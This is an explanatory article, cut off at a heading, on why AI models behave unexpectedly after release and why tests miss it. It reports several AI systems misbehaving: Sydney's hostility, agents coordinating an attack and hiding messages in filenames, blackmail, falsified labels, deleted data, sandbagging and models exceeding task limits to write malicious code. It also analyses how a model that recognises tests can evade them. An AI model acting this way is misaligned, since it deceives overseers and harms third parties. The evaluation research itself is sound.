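# Unanticipated behaviour of AI models after release: new uses, new prompting methods and groups of agents

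## What counts as an unanticipated behaviour

An unanticipated behaviour of an AI model is something the model does in use that its developer had not predicted specifically enough to test for or prevent. The models are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software that writes code or handles office tasks. Developers test these models before release, often for months, but people then use them for purposes, in conversations and with other software that the tests did not include. The resulting surprises range from odd turns of phrase to attacks on real companies. They arise mainly when people find new applications for a model or new ways of prompting it (a prompt is the text a user sends), or when many models interact.

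### How a model reaches its users

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model on a vast body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Post-training, the second stage, turns the model into an assistant. The developer first trains it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model then writes its own answers, and the developer scores them and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning). Post-training accounts for a growing share of the gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review. The developer chooses the texts and the scores but does not write the behaviour down as a set of rules at either stage, and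 so has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) gives a fair picture of such testing in its account of the Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. Work began in the late summer of 2022 with red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, on the model without added safeguards. Experts then red-teamed the search product, while other testers looked for ordinary weaknesses without playing attackers. For an automated check, staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a second program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. The company released the product to a waiting list first and changed it daily. It acknowledged that this testing was limited, because testers find particular harms while users will have "millions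 of different kinds of conversations".

Learning about a model therefore continues after release. During deployment, people outside the testing team use the model, and developers keep changing it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

Users also interact with more than the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's messages. Microsoft calls it a metaprompt and gives the example "communicate in the user's language of choice". Bing's software sent the model these instructions with the user's message, the recent conversation and the top search results, and any of the four could change the answer.

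An agent can act as well as produce text. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines it simply as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. The tools might be a browser, an email account or a command line. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it as the system that processes inputs, manages the calls to tools and returns results. Usage varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was a response to the confusion. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs and grades tests. Judging an agent's behaviour requires checking what it did as well as reading what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports in its last message that it has booked a flight, and the evaluator has to check whether the airline's database holds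 a reservation.

The deployment context consists of who is asking and why, how long the conversation has run, and which instructions, tools and other agents are present. A model with the same parameters can behave well in one context and badly in another.

### Unanticipated by whom, and in how much detail

The word "unanticipated" doesn't specify who failed to anticipate a behaviour or how detailed a prediction would have had to be. A behaviour may surprise a company's executives but already be familiar to a customer on its support forum. The forecast that a chatbot will sometimes be rude is likely to be right, but it is too vague for a tester to act on. A tester could check within an afternoon whether a particular chatbot starts insulting people after fifteen questions, many of them about itself.

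Four cases follow, depending on what people knew before release:

- Nobody had thought of it.
- People had warned of it in general, but nobody had predicted the particular form.
- Someone had predicted the particular form, and the developer did not test for it.
- The developer saw it in testing and released the model anyway.

A behaviour that nobody had thought of is unanticipated by any definition. The definition used here also includes behaviours covered only by a general warning. A behaviour that was specifically predicted but never tested for is harder to classify, because the prediction may have been in an outsider's paper that no one at the company had read. If the developer did know of the prediction, the failure was in the testing. A behaviour seen in testing does not count as unanticipated, even if it surprises the public. Real incidents are often borderline. Before OpenAI released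 the GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively in April 2025, some testers had felt that something was off but could not say what it was.

The distinction matters because each case calls for a different response. More tests cannot find a behaviour that nobody has imagined, so the developer depends on noticing trouble quickly after release. If there was only a general warning, someone needs to turn it into an experiment. If the experiment was run and the result was bad, the developer's decision to release needs examining.

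### Errors, attacks and emergent abilities

Developers foresee many bad outputs. Microsoft's early evaluations showed that Bing was more likely to make statements its sources didn't support when people asked for calculations, company earnings or exact dates, and the company published a warning. An invented earnings figure was therefore a kind of error that Microsoft had anticipated.

In a deliberate attack, by contrast, somebody is trying to produce the bad result. Developers expect such attempts, and Microsoft measured how often "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded. The particular trick may still be new to developers, so an attack can bring out an unanticipated behaviour, but many such behaviours occur without an attacker.

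The confusion with emergent abilities is older. The term became standard with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. In another, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

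Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jump to the scoring. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token (a word, digit or fragment) right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly as N grows. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent raises accuracy from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with a continuous measure, its jumps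 disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They had noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but replied that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they did not deny that emergent abilities can exist. Later work did not settle the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams still has a tipping point under continuous metrics, which comes when a model's pre-training error falls below a certain level.

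Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the role of chance in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took a small open model, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with questions from one of those exams. With 5 per cent exam questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The split remained under a continuous measure. On this account, a single model's performance really does jump, but the probability of a jump changes gradually. These were small models with partly reset parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest systems, but it does explain why one training run per model size could mislead both camps.

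The dispute over emergence is quieter now but unresolved. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as an unsolved problem. Emergence concerns how a large model's abilities differ from those of smaller ones, which a developer can test once the large model exists. Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour in use that the tests did not reveal, and it can occur even when every benchmark score followed the predicted curve. The two overlap when a new ability goes unnoticed because nobody thought to try the task. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this possibility when they wrote that the full range of tasks these models can perform is probably unknown.

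### Sydney

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and within days users were posting hostile and lovesick messages from it. In the best-known exchange, with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, an old internal codename, told him it loved him and described a wish to escape its role as a search engine. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

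Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from the week after launch that the news site GeekWire quoted at length, traced the chatbot's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that a long conversation can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to take on the tone in which people address it. People were also chatting with the search engine for entertainment, a use the company "didn't fully envision". Microsoft responded by capping the number of exchanges in a session.

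Sydney's hostility, however, had drawn at least one complaint before Roose and others encountered it. Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum and pasted in the replies that gave Mollman's (2023) Fortune article, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, its title. Fortune could not authenticate the replies, but they closely resemble those that Roose and others received. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed out that the thread is a week older than ChatGPT. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, found another user there urging Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and a customer service representative who did not seem to know what product they meant. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first wrote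 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Sydney's behaviour therefore falls into more than one category. Users' taste for long, social conversations with a search engine was almost entirely unforeseen. But Microsoft had every reason to know the general risk that a public chatbot might become offensive, having withdrawn its Twitter bot Tay within a day in 2016 for racist posts. The insults themselves had already appeared in a trial in India. In its defence, Microsoft described the Indian trials as based on earlier models, so the complaints were evidence about a predecessor, but the company still had some notice. "The developer" in the definition has to mean the organisation, because otherwise a company could make any behaviour count as unanticipated by not reading the complaints about it.

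### The goblins

The second case is sillier and better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. The word "goblin" had become 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not look into it further for some months.

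Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures.

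The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, which left the goblins in ordinary conversations unexplained. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The habit had carried over from one context into others. It was probably made worse because developers reuse a model's own outputs in supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

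In GPT-5.1, the frequent mention of goblins is a clear example of a behaviour nobody had anticipated. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it, because a single goblin in an answer is harmless and a grader reading one answer at a time has nothing to mark down. The fault was only in how often goblins appeared across a great many conversations.

GPT-5.5 had the same habit, but OpenAI knew about it before release. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed at once that it kept mentioning creatures. OpenAI released the model with an instruction in the system prompt to suppress the habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice and forbade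 talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless plainly relevant.

### "None of this was unanticipated"

Some researchers think that calling these behaviours surprising excuses developers too easily. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, discusses three events. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage, splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces for separate agents. A group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, while instances of the model coordinated through public code repositories. "None of this was unanticipated,"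 Anderson writes. He cites two earlier papers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warned in general terms of dangers that arise from a group of agents but not from any single member. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* named rogue swarms, social engineering by several agents, and attacks split into harmless parts.

The claim is strongest for GTG-1002. Researchers had already published the splitting tactic itself, and a tester could have tried it, but Anthropic's monitoring failed when the group used it. This deliberate attack therefore belongs with the specific predictions. It is unclear whether Anthropic had tested for the tactic, and how well.

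The claim that the behaviour was anticipated is weaker for the OpenAI agents. "Rogue swarms" is a general warning about a type of event, not a specific prediction that agents would turn filenames inside a compromised package manager into a message board, set the board up again after OpenAI unknowingly wiped it, and, in their written reasoning, treat their peers' attacks as grounds to continue. The Mythos 5 case looks similar, though pressure on a maintainer is closer to what the literature had named. Both events also took place during testing, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals for its test. Neither is therefore strictly a behaviour in deployment, although the targets were real.

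Anderson is right that the excuse that nobody could have known fails for all three events, and it partly fails for Sydney. But he does not establish that the developers had anticipated these behaviours in a way that would have let them act, and his own survey of current practice suggests they had not. Apart from some basic tests in the system card (the developer's published safety report) for Anthropic's Opus 5, he finds only one multi-agent evaluation in any system card, a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses.

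## Why good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in use

A developer who tests a model, finds little wrong and releases it is drawing an inference from a sample. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The tests resemble the uses that will occur.
2. There are enough tests to show rare behaviour.
3. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.

If all three premises are true, the test results carry over to deployment. Carmakers reason this way when they crash a few cars to learn how the rest will perform in a crash. With language models, each premise is doubtful, and fixing one seldom helps with the others. For example, running ten times as many tests would still miss Sydney's insults if none of the tests were long conversations.

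### Whether the tests resemble the uses

A spam filter takes an email and returns one of two labels, so a tester can learn a good deal from a few thousand typical emails. A language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. Testers therefore have to select a sample, and they can only select from the prompts they think of.

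*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is an early description of this problem. A model's average error falls so regularly as developers add data and computing power that they can plan their spending around it, but its particular responses are much less predictable. Ganguli and colleagues called these models open-ended in their inputs, because users can write about anything, and in their outputs, which are hard to predict even for a fixed topic and task. An area of competence may therefore stay unknown until a user happens to enter a prompt that reveals it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a version of GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities through a product designed for one purpose.

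Real use differs from testing in several ways at once:

- The users are more varied than the testers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI with machine-written questions for the same purpose. The human ones were far more diverse. In dating conversations people were much less likely to ask outright, presumably for fear of offending a real match.
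- They have other purposes, like the players of AI Dungeon or the people who chatted with Bing for fun.
- Conversations run longer, as they did with Bing.
- The model may have tools, memory and a harness that the tests left out.
- The stakes are real, whereas the money, patients and files in a test are usually invented.
- The product changes. Developers go on updating the model and its system prompt, and the old results describe the old version.
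- Other agents may be present, with effects that no test of a single model can show.

Even changing the format of a test can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, and that the size of the difference could not be predicted from one format alone. Changes in the surrounding software also affected some models about ten times as badly as others. A developer who tests the bare model with multiple-choice questions therefore knows rather little about how a customer's agent built from it will behave.

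The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls the mismatch between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap" and gives several causes. Models can reach the right answers on multiple-choice benchmarks through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Benchmarks can also miss bad behaviour. In one study the report cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also cannot think of everything. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense got round some models' safety training.

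A test can also measure the wrong thing, even when it closely resembles real use. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A test that scores only the size of the discount would rate them equally. Similarly, in robotics simulations, controllers that only switch motors fully on or fully off have matched the scores of ordinary controllers, although such jerky control can damage real hardware.

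*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of runs. The paper attributes this mostly to safety training that did not resemble the model's use as an agent. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

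The obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3 per cent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 per cent. But misbehaviour did not become less frequent in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

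Their next experiment is the best evidence for the premise. They trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant faces no temptation itself and has no tools. Even so, 3 million tokens of this material improved the test result as much as roughly 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and the resulting model also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in the separate audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at 19 per cent.

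So good behaviour can carry over between situations that look quite different, and where it does, the tests need not contain every use. Developers still have to measure how far it carries over, and the audit used to measure it here was also a finite test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail scenarios and related ones, but Kutasov and colleagues do not treat this as a guarantee for every situation. Their results give a reason to trust a test more when the developer has kept it, and anything resembling it, out of the training data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) also recommends taking test conversations from past use, which a later section discusses.

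### How many tests it takes to see something rare

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that N of them all go well is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any conversation, 1,000 tests have only a 10 per cent chance of showing the failure, and 10,000 tests have a 63 per cent chance. In 10 million real conversations, the expected number of failures is 1,000.

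Testers have to work backwards from n tests without a failure to how large the probability of failure, p, could still be. They usually find the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

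Ten thousand clean tests are thus still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 cases in 10 million conversations, although the true rate may well be zero. To lower this upper bound to one expected case in 10 million conversations, the developer would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsified labels. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a test of that size was easily enough to reveal the problem. As models improve, testers need many more runs to find the faults that remain.

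OpenAI also had the new model redo the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Thirty-four results reached grade 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. None reached grade 4, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of grade 4 misbehaviour could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

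All these calculations assume that each kind of conversation is as common in testing as in use. The failure rate in use is an average of the rates in every kind of context, weighted by how often users create each one. The failure rate in testing is weighted by how often testers create each one, so a context they never create has no effect on the result, however badly the model behaves there. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are long and social, that the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of these and nowhere else, and that every test is short. Every test will then be clean, however many are run. But 10 million real conversations will include 100,000 long, social ones and about 5,000 failures, which is more than the limit of 3,000 that 10,000 clean tests appeared to set.

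The assumption that tests are independent fails just as easily. Anthropic's blackmail suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). A developer who ran such a suite ten thousand times would learn a lot about those three scenarios but little about any other. The rule of three also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they cannot catch a behaviour at all, such as one harmless mention of a goblin in a single answer, running more tests does not help.

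Testers deliberately look for failures, so one of their tests can be more informative than many randomly chosen conversations. If a fault is 100 times as common in deliberately hard cases as in ordinary use, 10,000 hard tests without a failure imply a rate of at most about 3 in a million in ordinary use. This is a good argument for red-teaming, and it explains why testing finds as much as it does. But the calculation requires testers to know roughly how much more common the fault is in their hard cases, which they cannot know for a fault that nobody has imagined. Hard tests are also poor at estimating ordinary error rates. OpenAI builds some of its benchmarks around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Statistical methods can partly fill this gap by extrapolating from a modest number of tests to much rarer events,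 as a later section explains.

How much a rare failure matters depends on its severity. A company can tolerate 3,000 irrelevant mentions of goblins in 10 million conversations, but probably not 3,000 deleted databases.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen fitted some of its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during the test. More tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how testing can fail however realistic and numerous the tests are. The paper also describes a similar case that nobody designed. Researchers who were evolving simulated organisms wanted to keep replication rates low, and checked the rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved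 to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast at all other times. Selection produced this behaviour without anyone intending it, so the argument does not depend on whether a language model has desires or understanding.

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Test results are misleading only when the model acts on that recognition. Of the three, saying so is the easiest for researchers to count. It usually happens in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

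Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example of a model noticing a possible test. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and its chain of thought included a plan to give some wrong answers. Such deliberate underperformance is known as sandbagging. The model then wrote that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted the correct answers.

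Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a simple game-theory model. In the model, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. The company initially considers the assistant equally likely to be sound or misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to plant security holes in customers' code.

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants a hole in 1 per cent of tasks, test or not. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean run therefore lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000, and the company can feel reassured.

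The assistant may instead have two separate probabilities of misbehaving, p_test in tests and p_use in real tasks. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then (1 − p_test)^1,000, which does not depend on p_use. If p_test is zero, a misaligned assistant is as certain to pass as a sound one, so a clean run does not change the odds that the assistant is misaligned, however many tests the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the company learns nothing about behaviour in use from testing when three conditions hold together: the system acts strategically, it can tell tests from use, and only outcomes in use matter to it.

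If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, testing again catches most misaligned assistants and limits the damage done by the rest. The probability p of planting a hole is then the same in both, so an assistant that wants to plant as many holes as possible has to balance the damage against the risk of exposure. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001, which maximises (1 − p)^1,000 × p × 10,000. At that rate it passes the tests only 37 per cent of the time, and when it does pass, it plants about 10 holes in 10,000 tasks.

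When an AI assistant can only sometimes tell tests from real use, the value of extra testing depends on where the clues appear. If real use often contains a clue that no test could contain, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that clue and misbehave only afterwards, so extra tests will never expose it. If instead tests often contain a giveaway and real use seldom contains any clue, the absence of a giveaway suggests real use. The assistant will then sometimes misbehave in a test that happens to lack one, so extra tests do help.

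Kovařík and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real systems directly from such a simple model. They also discuss the view that the problem is overrated because developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality or detect scheming by inspecting a model's internals. They reply that these are guesses about future methods, which researchers should build and try. Some findings hold even in the worst case. For example, a model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

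### How often models recognise tests

The most direct measure of evaluation awareness is how often models write that they might be in a test. In OpenAI's rerun of past coding tasks, 9.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's results contained such reasoning, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original work sessions, which came from a mix of models, so models sometimes express this awareness even when the task is genuine. In June 2026 Anthropic described stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found stated awareness below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. These figures come from different tasks and graders, so they cannot be used to rank models across studies.

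Some of the increase is a by-product of training for ability. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the rate of stated awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no such tests. On tests of ability it stayed at zero. Metagaming, the company's term for a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work, rose on both kinds of test. It was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

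Counting a model's written statements misses anything it recognises but does not write down. In a scenario testing whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs between the end of the ability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its other reasons.

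Researchers have therefore begun to look inside the models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the model as talking to a real user and the other described it as talking to an AI evaluator. They then tried the probe on real conversations and questions from an honesty test. Given one of each at random, the best version of the probe picked out the test question more than 70 per cent of the time in all six open models studied, where guessing would give 50. Yet a second model, used to check the answers to the honesty test, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of them. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when answering the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like.

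The probe's success rate is only a little above 70 per cent, and part of what it detects may be the style of benchmark questions. It does detect something relevant, however, because when Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' activity towards the test side, the models wrote about being in a test more often. The distinction was already present in models that had only been pre-trained, and supervised fine-tuning sharpened it.

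Anthropic applied a similar approach to a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, internal activity suggested that the model was considering that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In a breakdown by conversation turn, 6.5 per cent of turns showed awareness only internally and 0.8 per cent only in the text. On these figures, counting only the model's statements would miss most of the awareness. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 also did not always put its awareness into words.

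### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The simplest check is whether it behaves better when it mentions a test, but the result is easy to misread. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent of samples, and that these samples were less deceptive overall. This correlation turned out to come from differences between the test environments. Within any one environment, samples with awareness were not consistently more honest, and Apollo Research withdrew its view that the correlation was clear evidence of GPT-5 adjusting its behaviour.

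Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. The usual technique, called steering, adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity while it writes. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (2025) used steering on several open models and found a significant effect on how safely they behaved, though the effect differed from model to model. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stated awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported more covert misbehaviour after researchers removed awareness and less after they added it. The company Goodfire and UK AISI likewise found that stated awareness inflates the measured safety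 of open models, according to Bharadwaj's summary of their work.

Steering is a crude intervention. At high strengths it made one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied return empty answers, so some changes in behaviour may be side effects of the steering. Still, several experiments with different models have found that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. The size of the effect is much less certain, and a developer cannot assume that a figure from one model holds for another.

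Evaluators have started to withhold results or verdicts when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had often written that it was in a test and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

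Test results are still some evidence of how a model will behave in use. Most test transcripts contain no sign, stated or internal, that the model knew it was being tested, and a developer can check whether a result holds when the others are excluded. When OpenAI counted only the coding tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than its predecessor. The tests can also be hard to recognise. When a model was shown reruns alongside the original sessions and had to pick the real one, it chose GPT-6 Astra's rerun 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the imitation were perfect. Anthropic considered the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview low enough, together with other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. These arguments support comparisons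 between models better than absolute claims of safety, because OpenAI's filter would miss awareness that leaves no trace in the text.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, the model went beyond the task in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included writing malicious code for an outside open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it went beyond the task in 2 of 500 runs. But in its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified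 a simulation, these runs are weak evidence about what it would do to a real project. However, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and had then gone beyond their tasks in real systems. When OpenAI published the results in September 2026, UK AISI was still running experiments to find out how much the belief that it was in a simulation influenced GPT-6 Astra's actions.

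## Uses the developers had not planned for

In a new application the model stays the same, but the purpose, the users or the stakes differ from those its developer tested. Many new applications work well, and some become products. Others expose a weakness that did little harm in the uses the developer planned for. A few are harmful in themselves, and these are a problem because the model does them competently.

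GPT-3's ability to write code was a welcome surprise. OpenAI let outside users try the model from June 2020, and within weeks they were posting demonstrations in which it turned a plain description of a web page into working code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note that nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to do this, and they call the ability rudimentary. GPT-3 solved none of their 164 programming problems, while Codex, a model OpenAI had since trained on code, solved 28.8 per cent with one attempt at each. By the summer of 2021, Codex was suggesting code to programmers in GitHub Copilot.

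### Personal advice and the GPT-4o update

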